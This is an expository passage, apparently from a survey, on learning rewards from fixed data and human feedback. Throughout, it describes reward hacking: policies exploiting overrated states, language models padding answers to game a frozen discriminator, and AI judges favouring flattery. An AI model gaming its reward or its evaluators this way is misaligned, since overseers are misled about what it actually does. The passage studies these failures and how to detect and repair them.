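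In Meta-World, the policies had to reach goals that were not in their training data. On peg insertion, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with an all-zero reward and 92% with the negated reward, compared with 58% for copying the data. But the success rate for inserting an object by hand fell from 80% with the true reward to 36% with the all-zero reward.

These scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose how pessimistic to make most of the algorithms by comparing true scores from a few trial runs for each combination of dataset and reward. A developer who doesn't know the true reward can't do this.

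### Why staying within the data can be enough

A pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to actions missing from the data, which lowers the value of any earlier action that leads to them. The policy therefore avoids recorded actions that would eventually take it outside the data. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

Suppose the mopping robot's log contains long runs of kitchen mopping and one trip through the door to the study, after which the owner stops recording. Someone then negates the rewards, so mopping the kitchen gives −1 and going through the door gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, mopping forever is worth −10. If the algorithm values the unrecorded study at −10, the lowest return possible with rewards between −1 and 1, going through the door is worth 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9, so the robot leaves. If it values the study at −20, going through the door is worth −18, so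 the robot keeps mopping. ATAC and PSPI allowed values as low as twice the lowest possible return, here −20. A robot that copies the log would sometimes leave, because the log includes a trip through the door.

The general argument defines a cost $c(s,a)$ that is 1 if a state-action pair is missing from the data and 0 otherwise. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward in the log, right or wrong. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

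$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a) = 0$$

The proof uses the fact that such an algorithm does well under every reward that agrees with $\tilde r$ on the data. One of these rewards is $\tilde r - \lambda c$, which is very low outside the data when $\lambda$ is large. Under this reward, a policy that often leaves the data gets a poor return, so the algorithm must output one that rarely does. Like the usual guarantees for pessimism, the result assumes that the data cover the best policy.

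Whether the policy is good then depends on which policies can stay within the data. A dataset has a positive data bias if, for every wrong reward in a given class, maximizing that reward while staying within the data gives nearly the best true return. If the true return falls short of the best by at most $\varepsilon$, the degree of bias is $1/\varepsilon$. Data from an optimal policy have infinite bias, because the only way to stay within them is to act optimally. Data from an expert who occasionally makes bad choices can lack this bias, because a policy can repeat those choices and still stay within the data.

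Data from poor policies can also have a positive bias. In one grid world, the true reward is 1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings stop early when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever, so the longest recordings are the successful ones. The algorithm gives the lowest value to recordings that end early and penalizes rarely recorded state-action pairs. It finds the same route to the key with zero, random and negated rewards. A policy that copies the data fails because the recorded actions include steps toward the lava.

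In this example, whoever stopped the recordings supplied information about the task. Li and colleagues did the same in the Meta-World experiments by ending an episode with a terminal signal when the arm reached its goal. The algorithms treat the signal as marking a state where the agent can remain indefinitely. In the original environment, successful and failed episodes have the same length, and the data generally have no positive bias.

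The same mechanism can make a policy safer. In 16 datasets with safety costs, the researchers deleted every step that incurred a cost and ran ATAC on the rest without any safety constraint. ATAC met the cost limit on 9 datasets, while the best specialized algorithm for each task met it on 7. ATAC failed badly on tasks that involve driving in a circle, with costs up to six times the limit.

### Wider data and harmful data

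More varied data can make a policy more sensitive to errors in the reward. On Hopper, ATAC trained with the true reward scored 84.8 on the medium data and 101.5 on the mixed data. With the negated reward, its score fell from 91.5 on the medium data to 48.1 on the mixed data. The two datasets also differ in other ways, but the result fits the theory. If the owner adds long recordings of mopping the study to the log, the robot can stay in the study without departing from behavior the data covers, so training on a learned reward that overrates the study can lead it to go there.

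A dataset can also favor bad behavior. Suppose the owner stops recording once the robot has mopped thoroughly, but keeps recording when it only wipes the floor quickly. The true rewards are 1 for thorough mopping and 0.2 for a quick wipe. If the algorithm values what happens after the end of a recording at −20, thorough mopping is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17, while quick wiping forever is worth 2. The robot wipes quickly even though its reward is correct. Li and colleagues warn of such cases, and add that relabeling a dataset with another reward may not easily correct its social biases.

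### A weaker effect in later work

Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, tested constant and random rewards with a different algorithm, TD3+BC, which penalizes departures from the recorded actions. Across 13 datasets, 12 from D4RL and one from a 3D game, the total score was 1,026 with the true reward, 468 with a constant reward and 318 with random rewards. Copying the recorded actions scored 616, more than training with either the constant or random rewards.

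The results differ most on HalfCheetah's expert data, where TD3+BC scored 96.2 with the true reward but 10.9 with a constant reward. ATAC had scored over 92 on such data with every wrong reward. One likely reason is that Sestini and colleagues used a fixed penalty strength, whereas the 2023 study tuned pessimism for each reward. TD3+BC also rescales its value estimates to a standard size, which could magnify noise when the rewards are random and centered on zero.

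The paper's own method, which learns a reward from ranked trajectories, scored a total of 1,052 on the D4RL datasets, with the best of several ranking sizes chosen for each dataset. Because trivial rewards did so badly, this total is good evidence that the learned reward helped. In the 3D game, however, training with the learned reward scored 34.5, compared with 34.4 for the true reward and 33.1 for a constant reward, so the game is a weak test of the learned reward.

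### Controls for testing a learned reward

An evaluation of a learned reward on fixed data should therefore include a trivial-reward baseline: the same algorithm trained on zero, constant, random and negated rewards. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as well as the true one. The useful quantity is how much of the available improvement the learned reward achieves:

$$\frac{J_{\text{learned}} - J_{\text{trivial}}}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{trivial}}}$$

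where $J_{\text{trivial}}$ is the best true return with any trivial reward. For the small maze above, using the constant and zero rewards as the baseline, this is about 93%. For Hopper's medium data, the denominator is negative, so the task can't show whether the learned reward is any good. The baseline should have the same tuning budget and treat the ends of episodes in the same way, since either difference can change the scores substantially.

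The other control is to freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it, letting the policy practice freely, preferably from starting states that aren't in the log. This removes the pressure to stay within the data, so the policy can find states where the learned reward is too high. McKinney and colleagues tested their rewards this way in the two-room grid, and Yue and colleagues did the same for CLARE.

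Good performance within the data may also be fragile. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) found that legged robots trained offline were more vulnerable to disturbances to their actions than robots trained by interaction.

When a policy cannot practice freely, as in health care, a developer can at least train a second policy on the negated learned reward and compare the two policies' actions in recorded states. If they nearly always choose the same action, the learned reward has had little influence on the original policy.

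## Collecting new feedback on states the policy reaches

Keeping a policy close to the data limits the harm from overrated states but does not correct their rewards. If the people who supplied the data are still available, a developer can use new feedback from them to correct the reward. The developer optimizes a policy against the current reward, asks people to compare recordings of the policy's behavior with recordings of other behavior, refits the reward to the old and new labels, and repeats.

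The regret bound for a frozen reward includes one term that developers can't estimate in advance, the learned reward's error on the optimized policy. Developers can measure this error directly from recordings of that policy, because the recordings contain each state as often as the policy visits it. The optimizer also helps them find errors efficiently, since it steers the policy toward states whose learned reward is too high.

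### Five labels on the exploited state

Suppose the mopping robot's learned reward is 1 for mopping the kitchen and 2 for mopping the study, while the true rewards are 1 and −1. The owner compares ten-step clips. In the original data, only one clip in 100,000 shows the study.

If the owner labels 5,000 more pairs from the original source, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the 10,000 clips shows the study. On average, the owner would have to label 50,000 pairs to see the study once.

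The optimized robot goes straight to the study, so nearly all of its clips show mopping there. The owner compares five of them with kitchen clips and prefers the kitchen each time. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, if the study reward is 2, the study clip totals 20 and the kitchen clip 10, and the owner's choice has a probability of only 5%, nearly all of it from random answers. If the study reward is 0.5, the totals are 5 and 10, and the probability is 94%. Each label is therefore about 19 times as likely with a reward of 0.5 as with a reward of 2, and all five together are about 2.4 million times as likely.

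The study's new reward may not fall to its true value of −1. As in IRL with live interaction, the corrections stop once the robot returns to the kitchen, so the reward can stay too high for a robot that starts in the study.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tests this loop on the four control tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues had used, with a harder layout for the tomato task. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts from a flawed, hand-written reward. PBRR trains a neural network on preferences to learn a correction, which it adds to the original reward.

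In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward. They then sample recordings from this policy and from a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of human decisions. A program standing in for a person compares every recording from one policy with every recording from the other:

| Task | Flaw in the original reward | Resulting behavior | Recordings per policy | Comparisons per round |
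|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 79 | 6,241 |
| Glucose | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health | 39 | 1,521 |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed | Cars block the on-ramp | 19 | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts dry tomatoes as watered when the robot is at the sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | 19 | 361 |

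When the reward ranks two recordings wrongly, training can raise the better one's reward or lower the worse one's. PBRR favors lowering the worse one's by penalizing corrections to the better one, and it also penalizes corrections to pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. Without these penalties, training on the tomato task gave high rewards to whatever the reference policy did, and new policies went to the same few tomatoes instead of finding the others.

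Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, a single comparison can be enough to repair a flawed reward. Suppose the reward ranks a bad option first and the best option second among $n$ options, and the reference policy takes an option that is better than the bad one. Comparing the bad option with the reference policy's option lowers the bad option's reward, so the optimizer switches to the best option. If pairs are chosen at random instead, it takes $n/2$ comparisons on average to get one that includes the bad option, or 500 for 1,000 options. But if the second-ranked option is better than the reference policy's option without being the best, new comparisons agree with the reward, and the repair stops before the optimizer reaches the best option.

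After two rounds of repair, PBRR clearly outperformed all other methods on three tasks and matched the best of them on the traffic task. With more comparisons, it still matched or beat every other method, including ones that learned a reward from scratch or kept the policy close to the reference. Its policies also outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks.

The choice of what to compare mattered. One of the other methods learned a correction by comparing the current policy's own recordings with each other. On the tomato task, that policy always headed for the sprinkler, so the method learned only that passing more tomatoes on the way was better, and learned nothing about the tomatoes elsewhere. PBRR did about as well when the reference was an untrained policy, so a poor reference can work if it differs enough to be informative. Comparing different behaviors isn't always enough,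 though. Tien and colleagues also included older trajectories in their repeated queries, and this still didn't repair the reward.

PBRR also needs a reasonable initial reward. On the tomato task, it failed to repair a reward from a randomly initialized network. It also performed worse on that task when the simulated labels became noisy enough that a pair previously labeled correctly 90% of the time was labeled correctly only 75%.

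### New exploits after each repair

Repairing a reward removes the exploits that the optimizer found, but a longer or stronger search may find others. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by training new policies on the final repaired rewards. The policies did well on the traffic, glucose and pandemic tasks when trained for as long as during repair. Longer training further improved the pandemic policy and did not harm the traffic policy, but the glucose policy eventually got worse. The researchers had shortened the training in each round of repair to save time, and recommend training later policies for the same number of steps as during repair.

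New labels can also produce a different error. A standard method learned the tomato reward from scratch. After 1,800 comparisons, in which visiting more tomatoes was always better, it rewarded entering any cell with a tomato, although the true reward counts only the first visit. The next policy stayed on a single tomato. Performance rose and fell from round to round, so a developer who couldn't measure the true return wouldn't have known when to stop.

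The number of feedback rounds needed to fix the learned reward depends on how well each correction generalizes. In the earlier example of random errors in unvisited states, about 2.3% of the states have a learned reward above that of the demonstrated behavior, which is about 23 states out of 1,000 or 23,000 out of a million. Correcting 23 states one at a time is feasible, but correcting 23,000 that way is impractical unless lowering one state's reward also lowers the rewards of similar states.

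In Atari, feedback throughout training removed the loopholes that frozen rewards had left open. For language models, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of labeling, refitting and optimizing, with a larger "gold" reward model providing the labels instead of people. Exploitation decreased over successive rounds but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it limited how far the policy could be optimized.

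### When trying a policy could cause harm

A developer can't let a badly trained policy treat patients or drive on public roads just to see what it does. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead ask people about behavior that no agent has carried out. Their method, ReQueST, learns a model of the environment from earlier recordings and uses it to synthesize four kinds of trajectories:

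- behavior on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees
- behavior with the highest predicted reward, to find exploits
- behavior with the lowest predicted reward, to find unsafe states
- behavior unlike anything labeled so far

The user labels each step good, neutral or unsafe, and the method then refits the reward models and repeats the process. An agent uses the learned reward to plan its actions only once these rounds are over.

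In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, near the trap, during testing. Ordinary queries used recordings from the training environment, which rarely showed states near the trap. The resulting reward models detected no unsafe states, and the agents that used them failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered one.

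In the same test, the starting demonstrations had good states up and to the right of neutral ones, so the first reward model predicted that going farther in that direction, past the goal, would be even better. The queries with the highest predicted reward showed the agent in the far corner. The simulated user labeled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent had exploited it.

This test favored ReQueST, because the researchers supplied a correct model of movement and let the queries place the agent anywhere. When the starting position was the same in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than ordinary queries, and sometimes worse. It did help in a car-racing game that had no such change between training and testing, mainly because ordinary queries rarely showed the car leaving the road. It's unclear how much the search for exploits contributed. On the navigation task,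 removing the highest-reward queries didn't hurt performance, but removing the queries based on disagreement did.

Reddy and colleagues simulated all of their users. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) used ReQueST with human feedback and reported about a tenth as many unsafe acts as reinforcement learning typically requires. It leaves open how well the method would work on a real robot.

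For medicine and driving, the main difficulty is modeling the environment. Hospital records mostly contain ordinary treatments, so a model fitted to them is probably least reliable for the unusual treatments that an optimizer might exploit. A doctor could then judge a predicted outcome that would never happen. Collecting the original recordings can also be dangerous if it involves random behavior, as it did for Reddy and colleagues. They suggest using safe expert demonstrations and records of past failures instead.

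### New answers and new labels for language models

In research on language models, "online" can mean that the model writes new answers during training, or that someone also labels those answers. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) studied the first kind in *The Importance of Online Data*. They compared DPO, which trains only on recorded answers, with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers and a frozen reward model scores them. Both methods use the same human labels.

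They prove that DPO needs all-policy coverage, so the reference model must give a reasonable probability to every answer that any policy might write. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the reference model writes only A and B. Let $\beta$, the constant that multiplies the log-probability ratio in DPO's implicit reward, be 0.1, and suppose the implicit rewards of A and B are both just 0.01 too low. Each answer then has

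$$e^{-0.01/0.1} \approx 0.905$$

times its ideal probability. The remaining 9.5% goes to C, which no one has judged. The implicit reward is almost perfect on the recorded answers, but the model's KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

Reinforcement learning calculates the KL penalty from the model's own answers, so writing C incurs a penalty. Song and colleagues prove that if learned rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal policy's divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. The data then need to cover only policies within that distance, which is a weaker condition but can still be demanding. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20, and the optimal policy can make an answer up to $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, times more likely than the reference does.

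To test whether new answers help without new labels, they added a KL penalty on the model's own answers to DPO. They call the result HyPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged how often each model won:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
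| | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's win rate was still below the win rate earlier work reported for PPO. But these results show that part of the advantage of online training comes from checking what the model writes, even if no one labels it.

Methods that label new answers differ in how often they update the model that generates them. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a range from offline DPO, which uses only answers generated before training, to fully online DPO, where the latest model generates every answer. Iterative and semi-online versions update the generating model only periodically.

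*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared offline and online DPO at equal label budgets in protein structure prediction. Each method could request 100, 500 or 1,000 scores from a program. The outcome was a structural similarity score with a maximum of 1. The difference was negligible with 100 requests, but online DPO averaged 0.708 with 1,000, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. The comparison covers one protein with five random seeds, and a program's scores are more consistent than human judgments.

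Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that their online algorithm for language models needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. The algorithm also estimates the reward's uncertainty and selects informative comparisons, so the tenfold reduction in labels can't be attributed to fresh answers alone. The researchers extrapolate that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones.

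Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, offers another explanation for the advantage of iterative training. Iterative versions of DPO usually add a separate preference model, and Zhang found in controlled experiments that this model is a key factor in their success. Zhang therefore trains such a model on the fixed data and uses its predicted probabilities to train the policy offline. This explanation is compatible with the protein result, because each request in the protein experiment supplied new information about a new structure, whereas a loop in which a preference model labels the new answers adds no human judgments, so any benefit must come from how that model generalizes.

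*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that fully online training can expose ranking errors that fixed comparisons hide, but only among answers the model produces. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this limitation with optimism, which treats uncertain answers as better than their current estimates so that the model tries them. Optimism works only while people can still correct the mistakes it leads to.

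### Cost and delay

Collecting feedback in rounds is slow because people take time to answer and each round requires training another policy. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), developers often assemble a set of comparisons in advance and send it for labeling as a batch. Repeated rounds can also use batches. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) collected labels 50 at a time, because waiting for each answer before choosing the next question is often impractical. A plan that did not use the incoming labels did well early but then improved little, while choosing the pairs the model was most uncertain about started slowly and caught up.

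The human effort can also be smaller than the number of comparisons implies. PBRR's 6,241 comparisons per round on the pandemic task involve only 158 recordings. A person with consistent preferences could rank those recordings with roughly 1,000 comparisons, and the ranking would give the answers to the rest. Still, the recordings are long, and the experiments don't show how accurately people would judge them.

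### Exploits that the judge misses

The loop corrects an exploit only if the judge recognizes it. Suppose the robot's owner watches the study through a camera that shows the clean floor but not the ruined papers. The owner may prefer clips from the study, and five such labels would strengthen the evidence for the wrong reward.

The tomato task has the same problem, since dry tomatoes look watered to a robot standing at the sprinkler. PBRR's simulated labels came from the true reward, so this illusion couldn't affect them. A person who saw only what the robot sees might have approved of its behavior. Ibarz and colleagues' human labelers did make systematic mistakes, and continued labeling didn't remove the resulting exploits.

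Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to judge long sequences of decisions, such as managing public transit or a course of drug treatments. They suggest combining ReQueST with methods that help people evaluate complex behavior, including recursive reward modeling, in which other trained agents help with the evaluation. Simpler help may also be useful, such as showing the owner the papers after the robot has finished. Both kinds of help are meant to give the person judging better information, which more labels of the same kind can't do.

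AI judges reduce the cost of the loop but make their own errors. The language-model judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, for example, favored flattering answers much more than people did. If such a judge labels every round, refitting makes the reward agree with the judge, including in its preference for flattery. A developer can limit this by having people recheck a sample of the newest policy's answers, including those the AI judge scores highest.

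### When only the old data remain

Purely offline training is the only option when nobody who can judge behavior by the original objective is available to label anything new. This can happen with historical records, or when privacy rules prevent developers from contacting the people involved. If people are available but new behavior is too dangerous to try and no model can predict it reliably, they can still compare clips from the recorded data. Their labels help with behavior that appears at least in pieces in the recordings, but can't correct the reward for anything else. If the policy can safely produce new behavior but no one can label it, HyPO's results suggest that unlabeled samples are still worth collecting.

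If only a few new labels can be collected, the calculation and the repair experiments both support comparing the optimized policy's recordings with ordinary or demonstrated behavior. Comparing the policy's recordings only with each other can leave the whole exploit in place. These labels are best collected after optimizing at least as hard as the final training run will, because the repaired glucose reward failed only under longer training.

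## Whether fixed human data can specify values for strong optimizers

The experiments so far involve narrow tasks. A broader question is whether any fixed record of human behavior and judgments could tell a much stronger optimizer what people value. A pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. Behavior does not determine values.
2. Human data cover only situations that people have met.
3. Stronger optimizers find more of the errors that remain in a learned reward.
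4. Holding the optimizer back gives up the gains that made optimization attractive.

If all four hold, a developer has to choose between a policy that exploits its reward and one that barely improves on the people it learned from.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Many rewards can fit the same behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell chose among them partly by preferring simple ones. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that they penalized the size of the rewards, which leaves most states with a reward of zero. But they also assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether simplicity still helps when nobody knows how rational the demonstrator is.

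One way to model a person is as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns any reward into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and errors. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward belongs to at least one pair that fits, because a planner could ignore its reward and always output $\pi$.

Suppose the mopping robot's owner mops the kitchen every day but never moves the chairs. At least four pairs fit:

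| Planner | Reward | What a robot maximizing this reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves the same way whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the owner does, 0 otherwise | Copies the owner and leaves dirt under the chairs |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the owner does, 0 otherwise | Avoids everything the owner does |
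| Plans sensibly but is too tired to move chairs | 1 for each clean part of the floor | Moves the chairs and mops |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't favor the last row, although most people would guess it. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Adding a short instruction to that program, to apply the planner to the reward, gives a program for the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The pairs in the first three rows need only a description of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are almost as simple as a fitting pair can be. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also leaves the behavior unchanged and takes very little code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward from its exact opposite.

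Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that, for any policy, some reward gives that policy at least half of the worst possible regret. In the two-room example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 20, so whatever the robot does, some reward that fits the owner's behavior gives it a regret of at least 10.

Part of their case is the unproven claim that the pair people would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that such a pair would have to describe each human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right pair has the shortest program.

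One reply is that modest assumptions narrow the set considerably. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) resolves the ambiguity for problems with entropy regularization, where a demonstrator usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones. The frequency of the worse actions shows how much worse they are. If the owner picks one of two final actions 88% of the time, and the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that action's reward is about 2 points higher than the other's. However, an owner who tends to choose the worse action would produce the same 88% if that action's reward were 2 points lower, so determining which action has the higher reward requires an assumption about the planner.

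Another reply is to collect several kinds of data. Watching an optimal demonstrator in enough different environments removes most of the ambiguity, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this need not work when the person's rationality is unknown. The person's own statements may help more. If the owner remarks, "I really should move those chairs," the last row of the table looks right, but only if we assume that the remark expresses a goal and isn't just an apology to a guest. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

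Even the weak assumption that people follow their wishes more often than they act against them excludes the exact opposite of the true reward. The theorem therefore rules out learning values from behavior with no assumptions, but it doesn't show how many assumptions are enough.

### What a system needs to know to do better than people

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, expects the missing part to be large. In an Alignment Forum essay, he describes the "easy goal inference problem", in which an algorithm has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers the problem wide open. The table would already include the person's answer to every possible question, so further interviews would add nothing.

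The difficulty comes from wanting to outperform the demonstrator. A perfect model of the owner predicts that the chairs stay where they are, and a robot that follows it leaves them there. To do better, the robot needs a model of the owner's mistakes to determine which habits to drop and which to keep. Predictive accuracy can't select this model because all four rows of the table predict the same behavior. Existing methods mostly treat mistakes as random noise around rational choices, but real mistakes are often systematic.

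Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are nearly rational, such as driving, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He still thinks inferring goals from behavior is promising, and that IRL in simple domains might become a building block for something more general. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one early attempt at a better error model, which adapts a noisily rational planner to an agent with systematic biases.

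### Situations that nobody has met

Even a reward that is right about every recorded situation may be wrong about new ones. The owner has never had to decide whether a robot may rearrange the whole house overnight, so no demonstration or comparison covers it. The optimistic reply is that a reward model built from a pretrained language model has already learned from a great deal of human writing, including plenty about water damage to documents. It might therefore give a low score to mopping a floor covered in papers even if nobody labeled such a clip.

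Some evidence shows that learned rewards can carry over to new tasks. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) learned rewards from worked solutions in school arithmetic, medicine and a broad mix of subjects. They used each reward to pick the best of 16 answers written by a different language model. Accuracy improved in all 18 combinations of reward and task, 12 of which used a reward learned from another subject. On arithmetic, one reward learned from medical reasoning added 12.1 percentage points, as much as the corresponding reward learned from arithmetic. The arithmetic reward transferred less well to medical questions, adding 3.0 points compared with 11.5 for the medical reward.

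This is evidence about skill, and sound reasoning has much in common across subjects. Values may not carry over in the same way. Christian and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Gemma is more direct evidence about values. It supports the claim that pretraining fills in values where labels are scarce, but a developer with few labels would get values that depend on which starting model they chose.

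Applying IRL to a trained model is one way to examine what it has absorbed. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes this use and suggests comparing the learned rewards with cognitive models of how people infer each other's goals. This could show that two reward models disagree, but someone would still have to decide which is right.

A reward model can also generalize well to ordinary new situations but poorly to those an optimizer picks. Bukharin and colleagues used a targeted search to find answers that even large reward models badly overrated.

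For some new situations, there may be no settled human value to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann cite findings that people's judgments of their own values change with the order of the questions. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science might reveal that what a person really wants was never well defined. In that case, a reward model would still output a number for the overnight rearrangement, but the number would partly reflect the developer's choices or the training procedure.

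### How stronger optimizers reach the remaining errors

An error in a reward does no damage if the optimizer can't find it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Pan and colleagues, examined this by training agents on nine flawed rewards in four environments and scoring them by the true reward. Some flawed rewards gave the wrong weights to the right considerations, such as commute time and acceleration in a traffic simulation. Others used a different quantity to represent the intended concept, or measured the right quantity in only part of the environment. Pan and colleagues looked in particular for phase transitions, which are sudden changes in behavior as agents become more capable.

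The two-room robot shows how such a change can arise. Let the learned reward be 1 for mopping the kitchen, 2 for mopping the study and 0 for the doors, with $\gamma = 0.9$. At each step, the robot compares the learned rewards it could collect over the next few steps:

| Steps considered | Staying in the kitchen | Going to the study | True return of the resulting behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10 |
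| 2 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | −9 |

Tests on robots that look one or two steps ahead would reveal no problem with the reward, but a robot that looks three steps ahead ruins the papers.

Stronger optimization can also cause gradual harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into two parts:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Here $q$ is an answer's true acceptability, $s$ is a spurious feature that earned reward in the preference data, and $\alpha$ is the weight on acceptability. In an example from the paper, training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward seemed predictive before training.

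As a simple case, let $\alpha = 0.4$ and suppose that $q$ and $s$ agree in nearly all of the training data. On a new question, a language model writes a plain acceptable answer ($q = 1$, $s = 0$) half the time and an impressive unacceptable one ($q = 0$, $s = 1$) the other half. The learned reward is 0.4 for the acceptable answer and 0.6 for the unacceptable one. Under the policy that maximizes learned reward minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the share of acceptable answers falls from 50% to 45% when $\beta$ is 1, to 12% when it is 0.1 and to 2% when it is 0.05.

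Optimization strength is distinct from model size, however. Gao and colleagues' larger policy, for example, exploited the reward no faster than their smaller one. We should expect more capable systems to find more errors mainly when they plan further, search more or train for longer.

### Rewards learned from demonstrations for language models

Recent work on IRL for language models tests this premise with rewards fitted to demonstrations. According to the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), reasons to use demonstrations are that preference labels can be noisy and expensive and that collecting them may mean showing private data to annotators. Most of the new methods follow Ho and Ermon in using a discriminator's score as the reward.

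In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. In one version, they trained the discriminator on a student model's answers, froze it and optimized the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, quite unlike the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

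Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, made the exploit easier to diagnose. Their reward depends on only eight features of an answer, including its length and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. They fitted it to 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 had written for adults or children, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on it with a KL penalty. A language-model judge compared the results with the original model's answers:

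| Starting point | Reward includes length | Win rate, frozen reward | Win rate, updated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the demonstrations | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original model | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the demonstrations | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Fine-tuning alone gave a win rate of 79.0%, so optimizing a frozen reward that included length undid most of the benefit of fine-tuning. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The fitted coefficients had already shown that the reward rose with length. With length removed, the frozen reward did almost as well as the updated one, even under full reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a reward learned offline can work once someone has found and removed its main loophole. It doesn't show that a developer can find every loophole,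 particularly when the reward is a large network without named features.

The discriminator's scores were also a warning sign that required no new labels. At first, demonstrations usually scored higher than the policy's answers. By the end of training on the frozen reward, they scored higher in only about 8% of comparisons. But a policy that had become better than its demonstrators would also outscore them under a correct reward, so a developer can't always tell improvement from exploitation using fixed demonstrations alone. Here, the policy's excessively long answers made the exploitation obvious.

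Updating the reward prevents some exploits, but the result isn't a lasting description of what the demonstrators value. An ideal discriminator gives an answer $y$ the score

$$D(y) = \frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(y) + \pi(y)}$$

where $\rho(y)$ is how often the demonstrators give that answer and $\pi(y)$ is how often the policy does. An answer that makes up 10% of the demonstrations and 30% of the policy's output scores 0.25. Once the policy matches the demonstrations, every answer that they contain scores 0.5, so the reward no longer favors any of them. An answer that neither side ever gives has no defined score. A stronger optimizer that inherited this final reward would therefore get almost no guidance from it.

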